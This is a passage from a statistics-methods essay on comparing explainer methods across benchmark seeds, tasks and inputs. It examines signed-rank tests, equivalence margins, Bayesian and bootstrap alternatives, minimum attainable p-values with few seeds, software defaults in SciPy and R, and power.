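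The tutorial also compared each of the ten pairs on each dataset separately, for a total of 540 comparisons. The test found no significant difference in 341 of them. The data supported practical equivalence with a probability above 0.95 in only 74 of those 341 (22%), and the rest were inconclusive. Forty of the 74 came from a single pair, a decision-tree learner and a slightly modified version of itself. Without that pair, the share falls to 34 of 291, or 12%.

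Significance can also mislead in the other direction, because adding test results can make a difference significant without making it any more important. On a dataset of hepatitis patients, naive Bayes and one of its refinements differed by less than one point. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the repeated test results and 0.048 with all 100.

### An interval for the five seeds

In the example with five seeds, A's scores minus B's are 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01, with a mean of 0.026. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of these five differences and their ten pairwise averages, is 0.03.

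The signed-rank test also gives an interval around the estimate. To check a candidate value d for A's true lead, we subtract d from every difference and run the test on the results. If d is correct, the results are symmetric around zero and the test will rarely reject. The interval contains every d that the test does not reject.

The ends of the interval are entries in the sorted list of 15 values, so there is no need to try out values of d. The smallest and largest entries give an interval from −0.01 to 0.05. This interval misses the true lead only if all five differences are above the true lead or all five are below it, which has a probability of 2/32, so the coverage is 30/32, or 93.75%. Dropping one entry from each end gives an interval from 0.005 to 0.045, with 87.5% coverage. Five pairs therefore cannot give a 95% signed-rank interval, but six pairs can give one with 96.9% coverage.

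The bolding rule marks B because the data are compatible with no lead for A, but they are also compatible with a lead of almost 0.05. Printing "0.03 behind (−0.01 to 0.05)" next to B in the table would show both facts in less space than the footnote explaining the bold type.

Many benchmarks do print a standard deviation after each score, but it does not help much with comparisons. In B-XAIC, Proszewska and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.87 ± 0.09 for Guided Backprop and 0.85 ± 0.12 for Saliency, two explainers based on gradients, on molecules that contain the relevant pattern. The standard deviations describe how much each explainer's score varies across the benchmark's seven tasks. The uncertainty of the gap depends on the standard deviation of the paired differences,

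s(A − B) = √(s²A + s²B − 2ρ sA sB)

where ρ is the correlation between the two explainers' scores across tasks. The table does not give ρ. If it were 1, the standard deviation of the differences would be 0.03. If it were 0, it would be 0.15. Dividing by √7 gives a standard error between 0.011 and 0.057 for a gap of 0.02. Even in the favourable case, a 95% t-interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.05. In the other case it would run from −0.12 to 0.16, and the table would contain almost no information about which of the two is better.

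### Standardised effect sizes

A milder reform is to keep the test and also report an effect size. In *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, Neumann, Plastino and colleagues reviewed all 69 articles that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2017. Nine used significance tests to compare classification methods, and none of the nine reported an effect size or the power of the test.

In their first example, Neumann and colleagues compare two versions of a nearest-neighbour classifier on mammogram data, one using the single most similar case and the other using the three most similar. Over ten test sets, the three-neighbour version was 2.08 percentage points more accurate on average, with p = 0.052 by a paired t-test. They also compute Cohen's d, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. Because d is 0.71, a medium effect by the usual cut-offs, they advise against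 dropping the study on the p-value alone.

The 95% interval for the same data runs from −0.03 to 4.19 points. It shows directly that a lead of four points remains possible, and it is in units that readers understand.

Standardised measures lose those units. In the second case, the same two classifiers differ by 3.36 points on another dataset, the signed-rank test gives p = 0.025, and the effect size is classed as small. The larger gap in accuracy therefore has the smaller effect-size label. The two cases use different measures (the second divides the test statistic z by the square root of the number of scores), but both measures shrink when the differences are noisy. In the five-seed example, A's standardised lead over B is 0.026/0.023 = 1.13, which is large by Cohen's cut-offs. It would still be 1.13 if all the differences were a hundred times smaller. For explainers that share a metric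 such as the AUROC, the raw difference is more useful.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Drug researchers often need to show that a cheaper or safer treatment works about as well as the standard one. An ordinary test can't show this, so they use a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin m, the largest loss they are willing to treat as unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by m or more, and rejecting it is evidence that any loss is smaller than m.

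The signed-rank test can do this with one extra step. To test whether B trails A by less than 0.06, the analyst subtracts 0.06 from each of the five differences, which gives −0.02, −0.03, −0.01, −0.04 and −0.07. All five are negative, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and the analyst can conclude at the 0.05 level that the gap is smaller than 0.06.

With a margin of 0.02, the remainders are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0 and −0.03. Three of the five are positive, which is evidence against B being within the margin, and the p-value is 0.75 after dropping the zero. B is therefore not significantly worse than A, but the test doesn't show that it is within 0.02 of A either. The bolding rule cannot mark this outcome and treats it as a success for B.

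An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that B is worse by m or more and one against the possibility that B is better by m or more. The analyst claims equivalence only if both tests reject, and reports the larger p-value. Running two tests requires no correction, because a false claim of equivalence requires both to reject, including the one whose null hypothesis is true. Adding 0.06 to every difference makes all five positive, so the second p-value is also 1/32, and A and B are equivalent within 0.06.

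Readers can get the same answers from the interval. B is non-inferior if the upper end, 0.05, lies below the margin m, and the two methods are equivalent if the whole interval, from −0.01 to 0.05, lies between −m and m. With five pairs this requirement is strict, because B must stay within the margin on every seed.

A benchmark could use this test to print in bold only the explainers shown to be within the margin of the top one. Under the present rule, fewer or noisier runs tend to put more explainers in bold, so a benchmark with low statistical power appears to have many joint winners. The same benchmark would have almost none under a non-inferiority rule, so researchers who wanted an explainer in bold would have a reason to run more seeds.

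### Who should set the margin

All of this depends on the choice of m. For classification accuracy, Benavoli and colleagues use one percentage point but note that other fields may need a different value. Explanation scores have no comparable convention, and it is harder to say how much a given loss in score would matter to anyone.

One approach is to translate the score into what a user would see. On the boron task, where a molecule has about 35 atoms and only one is correct, ranking one more atom above the boron lowers the AUROC by 1/34, or about 0.03. A margin of 0.06 therefore allows B to rank two more wrong atoms above the boron, on average. That seems a lot for such an easy task, particularly if chemists look only at the top-ranked atom.

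The same 0.03 means something different on the indole task. Indole, a structure of two fused rings, makes up about 31% of the atoms in the molecules that contain it. In a molecule with 11 relevant atoms and 24 others, there are 264 pairs to order, and a loss of 0.03 puts about eight more of them in the wrong order, which most users would hardly notice. A single margin for all seven tasks would be convenient but hard to justify.

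Arbitrary choices in the scoring give another lower limit. B-XAIC has a separate score for molecules without the relevant pattern, where no atom should stand out. A molecule scores 1 if none of its atoms has an outlying importance and 0 otherwise. An importance is outlying if it falls outside the middle half of the values by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). Proszewska and colleagues chose 1.5 by convention and recomputed the scores with other multipliers.

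| Explainer | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 2.0 | Multiplier 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.788 | 0.888 | 0.956 |
| FlowX | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.969 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.683 | 0.874 | 0.980 |
| GraphMaskExplainer | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.987 |

With the conventional multiplier, FlowX leads GNNExplainer by almost 0.04. At 2.0 they are level, and at 3.0 FlowX is behind. Deconvolution's lead of 0.13 over GraphMaskExplainer also becomes a small deficit at 3.0. Proszewska and colleagues find the ranking of all ten explainers largely stable, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between multipliers of 1.5 and 2.0. That is a fair description of the ranking as a whole, but when neighbouring explainers differ by less than 0.04 on this score, the choice of multiplier could determine which is judged better.

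Drug researchers often set the margin as a fraction of the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo. Random importances could serve as the placebo, since their expected AUROC is 0.5. In the five-seed example, A averages 0.824, an advantage of 0.324. Half of that would give a margin of 0.16, which is far too generous, while a tenth would give 0.03. The choice of fraction is still arbitrary, but readers can compare fractions across metrics.

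Benchmark builders are better placed to choose the margin than researchers comparing explainers, provided they publish one for each task before anyone submits results. A researcher who wants to claim that a fast explainer is as good as a slow one benefits from a wide margin, and one who has seen the scores can always find a margin that supports the claim.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities of the hypotheses that researchers care about, rather than a p-value. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it into a posterior. The margin m defines a region of practical equivalence from −m to m.

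The Bayesian version of the signed-rank test works as follows.

1. Start with the observed differences z₁ to zₙ and add one made-up difference, z₀, which represents the prior.
2. Draw random weights w₀ to wₙ that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (s, 1, …, 1). Each set of weights is one guess at how often differences of each size occur. The number s sets the strength of the prior.
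3. For this guess, imagine drawing two differences and averaging them. Compute the probability that the average lies below −m, inside the region, or above m. The last of these, for example, is θ₊ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ over all i and j for which zᵢ + zⱼ > 2m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (the tutorial uses 150,000 draws), and count how often each of the three probabilities is the largest.

The Bayesian test reports the three shares as the probabilities that B is practically better, that the two are practically equivalent, and that A is practically better, which add up to 1. In the tutorial's comparison of naive Bayes with one of its refinements, the ordinary signed-rank test gives p = 0.000001, which is very strong evidence that a difference exists. The Bayesian test gives a probability of 0.90 that the refinement is practically better and 0.10 that the two are practically equivalent, meaning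 that the difference is mostly too small to matter.

With the tutorial's default prior (s = 0.5 and z₀ = 0) and a margin of 0.01, the five-seed example gives a probability of about 0.89 that A is practically better, 0.11 that the two are equivalent, and exactly 0 that B is practically better. The zero is hard to believe after five runs, and it arises because the test gives weight only to the observed differences and z₀. None of these values is below −0.01, so no average of them can be either, and the test does not account for the possibility that B would win by 0.02 on a sixth seed.

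A Bayesian version of the t-test, which the tutorial applies to single datasets, avoids this problem by assuming that the differences are normally distributed. If the five seeds are independent, it gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With the tutorial's prior, its posterior for the mean difference has the same form as the distribution used in the ordinary t-test, so the result has a different interpretation but contains no more information from the data. The probability that A is better by any amount is 1 minus the one-sided p-value, or about 0.97.

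The prior has little influence in the tutorial, where one made-up difference is added to 54 real ones. Its expected share of the weight is s/(s + n), which is 0.9% for 54 datasets. Benavoli and colleagues checked this by moving z₀ to minus infinity and then to plus infinity. The probability for the refinement of naive Bayes, originally 0.90, stayed between 0.89 and 0.90.

With five seeds, the pseudo-observation z₀, which counts as half an observation, has an expected 9% of the total weight. Moving z₀ to either extreme changes the probability that A is practically better from 0.89 to about 0.84 or about 0.95. The tutorial suggests declaring a winner when this probability exceeds 0.95, so the verdict can depend on where the analyst places z₀. An analyst who uses this test on few runs should report the results for both extremes.

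The tutorial also describes a hierarchical model that uses every run on every dataset. Each dataset has its own mean difference and its own noise, and the means come from a common distribution whose centre is the quantity of interest. The model suits comparisons of explainers quite well, because it gives less weight to tasks where results vary more across seeds. But its results depend somewhat on the prior for how often outlying datasets occur, and seven tasks would provide little evidence about that frequency.

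### Stratified bootstrap intervals

Reinforcement-learning researchers often test agents on dozens of games with only a few runs each, so their results tables resemble those of explainer benchmarks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends stratified bootstrap intervals for this situation.

A stratified bootstrap treats the observed runs on each task as the whole population and draws new samples from each task separately, keeping the number of runs per task the same. For two explainers on seven tasks with five seeds each, the analyst draws five paired differences with replacement from the five on the first task, does the same on every other task, and averages all 35 draws. After a few thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

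The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works for almost any summary score, but it understates uncertainty when there are very few runs. With five seeds on a single task, there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible resamples, few enough to list in full for the example.

| Method | Interval for A's lead | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | −0.01 to 0.05 | 93.75% |
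| t-interval | −0.003 to 0.055 | 95% |
| Bootstrap | 0.006 to 0.042 | 95% |

The bootstrap interval is 37% narrower than the t-interval because it understates the uncertainty, not because it uses the data better. Resampling five values gives a variance of the mean that is only 4/5 of the unbiased estimate, and the percentiles don't account for how imprecisely five values determine the variance. The bootstrap therefore makes the evidence for A seem more conclusive than it is, with only 16 of the 3,125 resamples having a mean of zero or less.

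Averaging over tasks helps with the second problem. If the noise is the same on all seven tasks, the bootstrap interval for the average lead is only about 14% narrower than the corresponding t-interval. But the resampling keeps the same seven tasks, so even a very narrow interval applies only to them.

Agarwal and colleagues also prefer the interquartile mean to the ordinary mean. It pools all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest, so that one game with extreme scores cannot dominate the result. The benefit is doubtful for explainers, because with 35 runs the lowest quarter is about nine runs, enough to remove an explainer's worst task entirely and most of the next. In B-XAIC these would often be the tasks about rings, which are the hardest and arguably the most informative.

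### Almost stochastic order

The methods so far compare averages or typical differences. Almost stochastic order compares the whole distribution of A's scores with the whole distribution of B's. A is stochastically larger than B if, at every quantile, A's score is at least as high as B's: A's worst run beats B's worst, A's median beats B's median, and so on. Real distributions often cross somewhere, so the method measures how serious the violation is. With qA(t) and qB(t) for the scores at quantile t,

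ε = ∫ over t where A is lower of (qA(t) − qB(t))² dt / ∫ over all t of (qA(t) − qB(t))² dt

The ratio is 0 if A is never lower and 1 if A is never higher. Software reports ε_min, an upper bound on ε that allows for sampling error. Analysts declare A superior if ε_min is below a threshold of at most 0.5.

In the five-seed example, A's sorted scores are 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.85, and B's are 0.79, 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. A is higher in all five places, so ε in the sample is 0. The loss on seed 5 does not show up because the method sorts each explainer's scores separately and ignores the pairing.

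ε is very sensitive to failed runs. If A had scored 0.61 on seed 5, the sorted differences would be −0.18, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. The squared violation would be 0.0324 out of a total of 0.0364, giving an ε of 0.89, which clearly favours B. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate for the same scores still favours A by 0.03. Which measure is better depends on the use. For example, a chemist who will train one model and explain it once should worry about the one run in five that fails badly.

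In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) applied the method to explainers for language models that classify text. They compared their explainer, AGF, with the best of 11 existing ones on five datasets, using 500 runs per method and a threshold of 0.5. One of their scores is the average drop in the model's confidence when the words that the explainer ranks highest are masked. On four datasets, ε_min was between 0.04 and 0.11 for every score. On the fifth, a collection of Yelp reviews, it was between 0.81 and 0.92, which gives no support for AGF. The captions of the main tables still call the differences between AGF and the existing explainers significant, and only the text and the appendix mention the exception.

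The results also show that ε_min does not measure the size of a difference.

| Dataset | AGF | Best existing explainer | Lead | ε_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.498 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 0.078 |
| SST2 | 0.427 | 0.405 | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Amazon | 0.439 | 0.434 | 0.005 | 0.053 |

The lead on IMDB film reviews is 25 times as large as the lead on Amazon product reviews, yet ε_min is lower for Amazon. Multiplying all the gaps between two distributions by the same factor leaves ε unchanged, so a tiny but consistent lead can score as well as a large one. With 500 runs, almost stochastic order can confirm a difference of 0.005, which no user would notice. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also used one pretrained model per dataset, so the runs cannot reflect the variation between separately trained models. Almost stochastic order is a good check on whether an explainer is reliable across runs, but a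 table still needs to include the difference itself.

### The reply from those who test

Defenders of significance tests can answer that the alternatives also require arbitrary choices. The 0.05 level is a convention, but so are a margin of 0.01, a prior strength of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 for ε_min. Researchers have no margin to choose when the null hypothesis is no difference, but if a margin is required, each group could choose one that favors its own explainer.

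Anyone who needs a decision must still choose a threshold. Benavoli and colleagues derive theirs by assigning a loss of 20 to a wrong verdict and 1 to no verdict. A verdict with probability P of being right has an expected loss of 20(1 − P), which is less than 1 only if P exceeds 0.95. This threshold is more openly justified than a bare 0.05, but they give no reason in the tutorial for choosing a loss of 20 rather than 10, which would lower the threshold to 0.90. They acknowledge that reducing a posterior to a verdict brings back some of the black-and-white thinking they object to.

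The alternatives don't settle many more cases either. In the tutorial's 540 comparisons, the ordinary test left 341 undecided and the Bayesian test left 318. The Bayesian test classified 74 of the non-significant pairs as equivalent, but it left undecided 51 pairs that were significantly different under the ordinary test. With five seeds, the methods disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what the data don't show. The bootstrap interval excludes zero because the method treats the five runs as the whole population, and the Bayesian signed-rank test rules out a practical win for B because there were none in the five runs.

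This reply is right that a better formula cannot make up for the limited information in five seeds, but it is less convincing as a defence of bold type. Readers can criticise a margin that the benchmark's builders publish in advance, whereas under the present rule the noise in the runs in effect determines how large a gap goes unmarked. An interval from −0.01 to 0.05 shows how uncertain the difference is, while the bolding rule presents the same result as a tie for first place.

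With so few runs, a simpler option that both sides could accept is to report every paired difference. Five differences fit on one line of an appendix, and readers can use them to run any of these analyses with any margin or prior.

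## What three, four or five seeds can show

With three or four seeds, the lowest possible p-value of an exact one-sided signed-rank test is above 0.05, so every explainer stays in bold whatever the scores. With five seeds, the test can exclude an explainer only if that explainer loses on every seed.

### The smallest attainable p-value

The test gives the strongest evidence for A when A wins on all n seeds. All the ranks then have a positive sign, W− is 0, and only one of the 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns is that extreme. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/2ⁿ, and the smallest two-sided p-value is twice that.

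| Seeds | Signed-rank, one-sided | Signed-rank, two-sided | Rank-sum, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Suppose A scores about 0.95 on each of four models, while B assigns importances at random and scores about 0.50. The one-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the table shows B in bold next to A. GraphPad's *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value*, a support page for the statistics program Prism, gives the same two-sided minimums and concludes that the two-sided test has zero power with five or fewer pairs.

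With five seeds, the one-sided test rejects for only one of the 32 sign patterns, the one in which B loses on every seed. If B wins on a single seed, even by 0.001, the p-value is at least 0.0625 and B stays in bold, however far behind it was on the other four. With six seeds, three of the 64 patterns have a W− of 2 or less, which gives a p-value of at most 0.047. B can then win on one seed and still lose its bold if its lead there is one of the two smallest gaps.

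A test that flips the signs of the differences and compares their means has the same minimum p-values as the Wilcoxon test, because the mean is highest when every sign is positive. The minimums therefore do not come from the use of ranks.

The rank-sum test has lower minimum p-values than the signed-rank test because there are more ways to divide the pooled scores into two groups: 20 for three runs per explainer, 70 for four and 252 for five. With three runs each, the lowest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, reached only when A's worst score beats B's best, so significance depends on whether the threshold includes 0.05. With five runs each, A can lose four of the 25 comparisons between its scores and B's and still be significantly better (p = 0.048). The rank-sum test can therefore exclude explainers that the signed-rank test never could, but it does not suit scores that are paired by model.

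### Exact and approximate p-values

The minimums apply only to exact p-values. The normal approximation replaces the few possible values of W− with a smooth curve, so in very small samples it can return a p-value below the exact minimum. Some software applies a continuity correction, which moves the rank sum half a unit towards its expected value before computing z.

| Result | Exact | Approximation | With continuity correction |
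|---|---|---|---|
| A wins 3 of 3 | 0.125 | 0.054 | 0.091 |
| A wins 4 of 4 | 0.0625 | 0.034 | 0.0502 |
| A wins 4 of 5, losing by the smallest gap | 0.0625 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| A wins 5 of 5 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.030 |

For four wins out of four, the expected rank sum is 5 and its standard deviation is 2.74, so z is −5/2.74 = −1.83 and the one-sided p-value is 0.034. At the 0.05 level, the uncorrected approximation leads to the wrong conclusion in the second and third rows. The corrected version leads to the right conclusion in every row, though only narrowly for four seeds.

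Readers can use the minimum p-values to check a published table. If a benchmark with four seeds leaves some explainers out of bold at the 0.05 level, the test was not an exact signed-rank test on four paired differences. It may have been the approximation, the rank-sum test or a t-test, or the observations may have been something other than seeds, such as individual test inputs.

### What SciPy and R do by default

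Most researchers leave the choice of calculation to their software. The Python library SciPy now computes exact p-values for up to 50 differences if there are no ties or zeros. With ties or zeros, it works through all the sign patterns for up to 13 differences and uses the normal approximation for larger samples. By default, it drops zeros and makes no continuity correction. For three, four or five seeds, the default p-value is therefore always exact.

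Older versions of SciPy were less reliable, because a single zero difference made them switch to the normal approximation. Zeros are common when scores reach their maximum. On an easy task such as boron detection, two explainers can both have an AUROC of 1.00 on the same model. If this happened on one of five seeds and A scored higher on the other four, the old default dropped the zero, applied the approximation to the remaining four differences and returned 0.034, so B lost its bold type. The current default returns 0.0625 for the same scores, so B stays in bold.

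SciPy changed the default in version 1.15.0. Earlier versions could use the approximation in some cases even when the user had requested an exact p-value. Two groups with the same scores and code could therefore publish different bolded sets because they had installed different versions.

R, the other common choice, changed its Wilcoxon function more recently. According to the R Project's older help text, the function computed an exact p-value for fewer than 50 values without ties and used a normal approximation otherwise. In September, the R Project (2025) announced that the function can now also perform exact tests when there are ties.

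In a test log on CRAN, the archive of R packages, the older calculation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.05906 for data that include a zero difference, and the newer one gives 0.0625 for the same data. These are the approximate and exact values for five non-zero differences with the same sign. R's approximation includes the continuity correction. So in the example with one tied seed and four wins, the older version would have returned a one-sided p-value of 0.0502, and B would have stayed in bold.

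Rounding errors can also change the p-value. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two differences that should both be 0.05 can differ slightly after subtraction and receive different ranks. In an example with four pairs, SciPy returns a p-value of 0.5625 when it subtracts the scores itself and 0.5 when the user supplies the correct differences.

With five seeds, mistaking a zero difference for a nonzero one is more dangerous than a false tie between two gaps. If two mean scores should be equal but differ in the sixteenth decimal place, the software counts the seed as a win for one of the explainers. If that explainer won the other four seeds, the false win lowers the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031. Rounding the differences to a sensible number of decimals before running the test prevents this.

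### Power with five seeds

Suppose A really is better than B. The chance that it wins all five seeds depends on how large its average lead is compared with the variation in the lead from seed to seed. Let δ be the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, A wins any one seed with probability Φ(δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The power of the one-sided signed-rank test at the 0.05 level is therefore

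power = Φ(δ)⁵

For δ = 1, this is 0.841⁵ = 0.42. The table also gives the power with six seeds and the power of a paired t-test with five.

| Mean difference in standard deviations | Signed-rank, 5 seeds | Signed-rank, 6 seeds | t-test, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With five seeds, an explainer that is one standard deviation worse than the best stays in bold 58% of the time. If eight explainers were all worse than a known best explainer by that much, on average 4.6 of them would also be in bold. Reaching 80% power requires a difference of 1.71 standard deviations.

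In the running example, the differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 0.023, so 1.71 standard deviations is an AUROC difference of 0.039. With this much noise, a test on five seeds would detect a gap of 0.03, about one wrongly ranked atom on the boron task, only about 60% of the time.

Adding a sixth seed helps the signed-rank test more than a 20% increase in data would suggest. With five seeds, the test rejects a true null hypothesis only 3.1% of the time, although 5% is allowed, because the next possible p-value is 0.0625. With six seeds, the rate is 4.7%, much closer to the limit. The t-test has no such gaps between its possible p-values, which partly explains its higher power.

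Researchers in deep reinforcement learning faced this problem earlier, because their results vary greatly between runs and each run takes a lot of computation. A 2018 tutorial for them by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, *How Many Random Seeds?*, explains how the number of seeds affects the risks of detecting a false difference and missing a real one. It covers the t-test and bootstrap intervals, and warns that both can have inaccurate error rates when the data depart from the usual assumptions.

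### An experiment with three seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposed a deliberately strict procedure for researchers who can do only a few runs. They train both models with the same seeds and may claim an improvement only if a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean difference lies entirely above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

Du tried the procedure with three seeds on two image datasets and one collection of news headlines. In six comparisons, he made a training change meant to raise accuracy by half a point to two points, such as adding label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. In two more, he compared a model with an identical copy. He also ran Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of scores as unpaired.

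| Dataset and change | Mean gain in points | Bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p | Welch p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, small | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, medium | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, small | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, medium | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

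The strict procedure detected none of the six intended gains, and Welch's test detected two. Du regards this caution as a strength, but the first result was certain before he trained a single model. With three seeds, the smallest attainable two-sided p-value is 0.25, so the procedure could not have accepted a gain of 20 points either. (The values of 0.24 arise because Du estimated the p-value from random sign flips instead of listing all eight patterns.)

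The experiment also could not have produced false positives. In the comparisons without a gain, identical models ran with identical seeds and produced identical scores, so every difference was zero and every test gave p = 1. A useful check would have been to give the two copies different seeds and count how often each method reported an improvement. Without that check, the experiment cannot show that Welch's test is too optimistic. The two gains that Welch's test detected, both on news headlines, may well be real.

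The bootstrap intervals show why Du was right to require a second condition. A bootstrap sample from three differences has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only copies of the lowest one. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the ordinary bootstrap interval runs from the lowest difference to the highest. Du used a corrected version, which can move the ends inwards but never outside that range. The interval therefore excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time when the models do not differ. Five of his six intervals exclude zero, but this is much weaker evidence than it would be if the intervals had true 95% coverage.

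Du's procedure needs at least six seeds, or five with a one-sided test. Du expects it to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but with five, the smallest p-value an exact two-sided test can give is 0.0625, which is above his threshold.

### Whether a significant result would recur

If method A beats method B on all five seeds and B is no longer bolded in the results table, a second group running the same benchmark might still bold B. In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) studied how often a significant difference between two classifiers is significant again, in the same direction, when someone repeats the experiment on new data.

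Suppose an experiment gives a p-value just under 0.05 and the true effect equals the observed one. A repetition would then be significant about half the time, because its test statistic is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. Even for p = 0.01, the chance is only about 75%.

Berrar checked this with simulated data. In one study, he compared naive Bayes with a support vector machine on 20 synthetic datasets, repeating the comparison 1,000 times at each of 21 settings that ranged from no significant difference to a very large one. At the setting where the typical p-value was 0.0027, about 96% of the repetitions were significant. Across four studies, a replication rate near 95% required a p-value between 0.0016 and 0.0043, and he recommends a threshold of about 0.003.

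A one-sided signed-rank test needs at least nine seeds to reach a p-value of 0.003, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0039 with eight seeds and 0.0020 with nine. A two-sided test needs ten, which is the fairer figure because all of Berrar's tests were two-sided. His observations were datasets and cross-validation folds, so the exact threshold for seeds could differ, but the argument about results near the threshold applies to all three.

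Even these estimates are rough because a single experiment provides little information about the true effect. In tenfold cross-validation, a p-value of 0.0028 corresponds to an estimated replication probability of 95%, but Berrar's prediction interval runs from 42% to 100%.

His formulas show that five wins out of five are weak evidence. The simplest one uses A's observed win rate of 100% as its true win rate, which makes five more wins certain. A Bayesian version starts with all win rates equally likely and estimates A's chance of winning on a new seed at 6/7, so the chance of five more wins is (6/7)⁵, or 46%.

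Non-significant results are unstable too. In another of Berrar's simulations, where the typical p-value was 0.085, 200 of 1,000 repetitions were significant. In the running example, A leads by 1.13 standard deviations and wins four seeds out of five, which is not significant, so B is in bold. If the true lead is 1.13 standard deviations, A would win all five seeds in half of all repetitions, and B would not be in bold in those.

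### The defence of few seeds

Researchers usually stop at five seeds because more would take too much compute. In a benchmark with seven tasks, each additional seed means training seven more networks and running every explainer on each. Some explainers evaluate the model hundreds of times per input, and for large models even a second training run may be infeasible. Requiring ten seeds would favour well-funded laboratories and could discourage others from building benchmarks.

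Defenders can also argue that small differences between explainers hardly matter. If a benchmark is meant to expose methods that fail badly, five seeds are often enough. When two explainers differ by three standard deviations, the better one wins on all five seeds 99% of the time. An explainer scoring 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 is clearly better than one scoring 0.51, 0.48 and 0.50 on the same models, even without a significance test.

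This is a good argument for running few seeds, but not for combining them with the bolding rule. With three or four seeds, both of those explainers would be in bold under an exact signed-rank test, which would hide the obvious difference between them. Researchers with so few runs would do better to report the individual scores and leave out the test. If they need a rule for four seeds, they could set the significance level at 0.0625 in advance and accept a slightly higher risk of a false exclusion.

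The argument that training more seeds takes too much compute is also weaker for small networks than for large ones. Da Costa and Modenesi ran ten seeds per task for their graph neural networks. When benchmark builders publish their trained models, later researchers can apply new explainers to them without repeating the training.

### Choosing the number of seeds in advance

Whether five seeds are enough for a particular benchmark is a question that a few pilot runs can help to answer. The analyst needs the smallest difference worth detecting and an estimate of the standard deviation of the paired differences, and their ratio is δ. For a one-sided signed-rank test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the number of seeds is roughly

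n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842)²/δ² + 1.645²/2) / 0.955

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for the 5% level and 80% power. The second term corrects for estimating the standard deviation in a t-test, and 0.955 is the efficiency of the signed-rank test relative to the t-test in large samples of normal data. The formula gives 8 seeds for δ = 1 and 28 for δ = 0.5. Its result can be one or two seeds too low in such small samples because the exact p-values move in steps, so a quick simulation is a sensible check.

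Suppose the five seeds in the running example were a pilot, and a difference of 0.03 matters. With a standard deviation of 0.023, δ is 1.3 and the formula gives six seeds. The exact power with six seeds is 0.83 if the differences are normal.

But five runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.066. A cautious analyst might plan with a value that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed, such as the upper 80% confidence limit of 0.036. The formula then gives 11 seeds, almost twice as many. Correcting for comparisons between the winner and several rivals would raise the number further.

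The analyst must also fix the number of seeds before seeing the final scores. Suppose a researcher runs five seeds, finds that A has not won all of them, adds a sixth and tests again. If the explainers do not differ, the first test falsely favours A 3.1% of the time. The second test raises the overall rate to 5.7%, above the nominal 5%, although each test is valid on its own. Each further seed added this way raises it again. For the same reason, the pilot runs should only inform the plan, and the final test should use new seeds.

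## What counts as a separate observation: seeds, tasks, models or inputs

If a benchmark has five seeds, seven tasks and 1,000 test inputs per task, researchers could run a signed-rank test on 5, 7, 35 or 35,000 paired differences from the same scores, depending on whether they count seeds, tasks, models or inputs. The larger counts can produce extremely small p-values even if the researchers train no more models.

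### The unit of the test and the claim it supports

A significance test treats its observations as independent draws from a larger collection, and its result applies only to that collection. If every difference comes from one trained network, a small p-value can't show that the result would hold for another network.

| Unit | What changes between observations | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
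| Test inputs | The molecule, image or text | A claim about one trained model |
| Seeds | The trained model | A claim about one training procedure on one task |
| Architectures | The type of network | A claim about similar networks on one dataset |
| Tasks | The prediction problem and its data | A claim about tasks of that kind |

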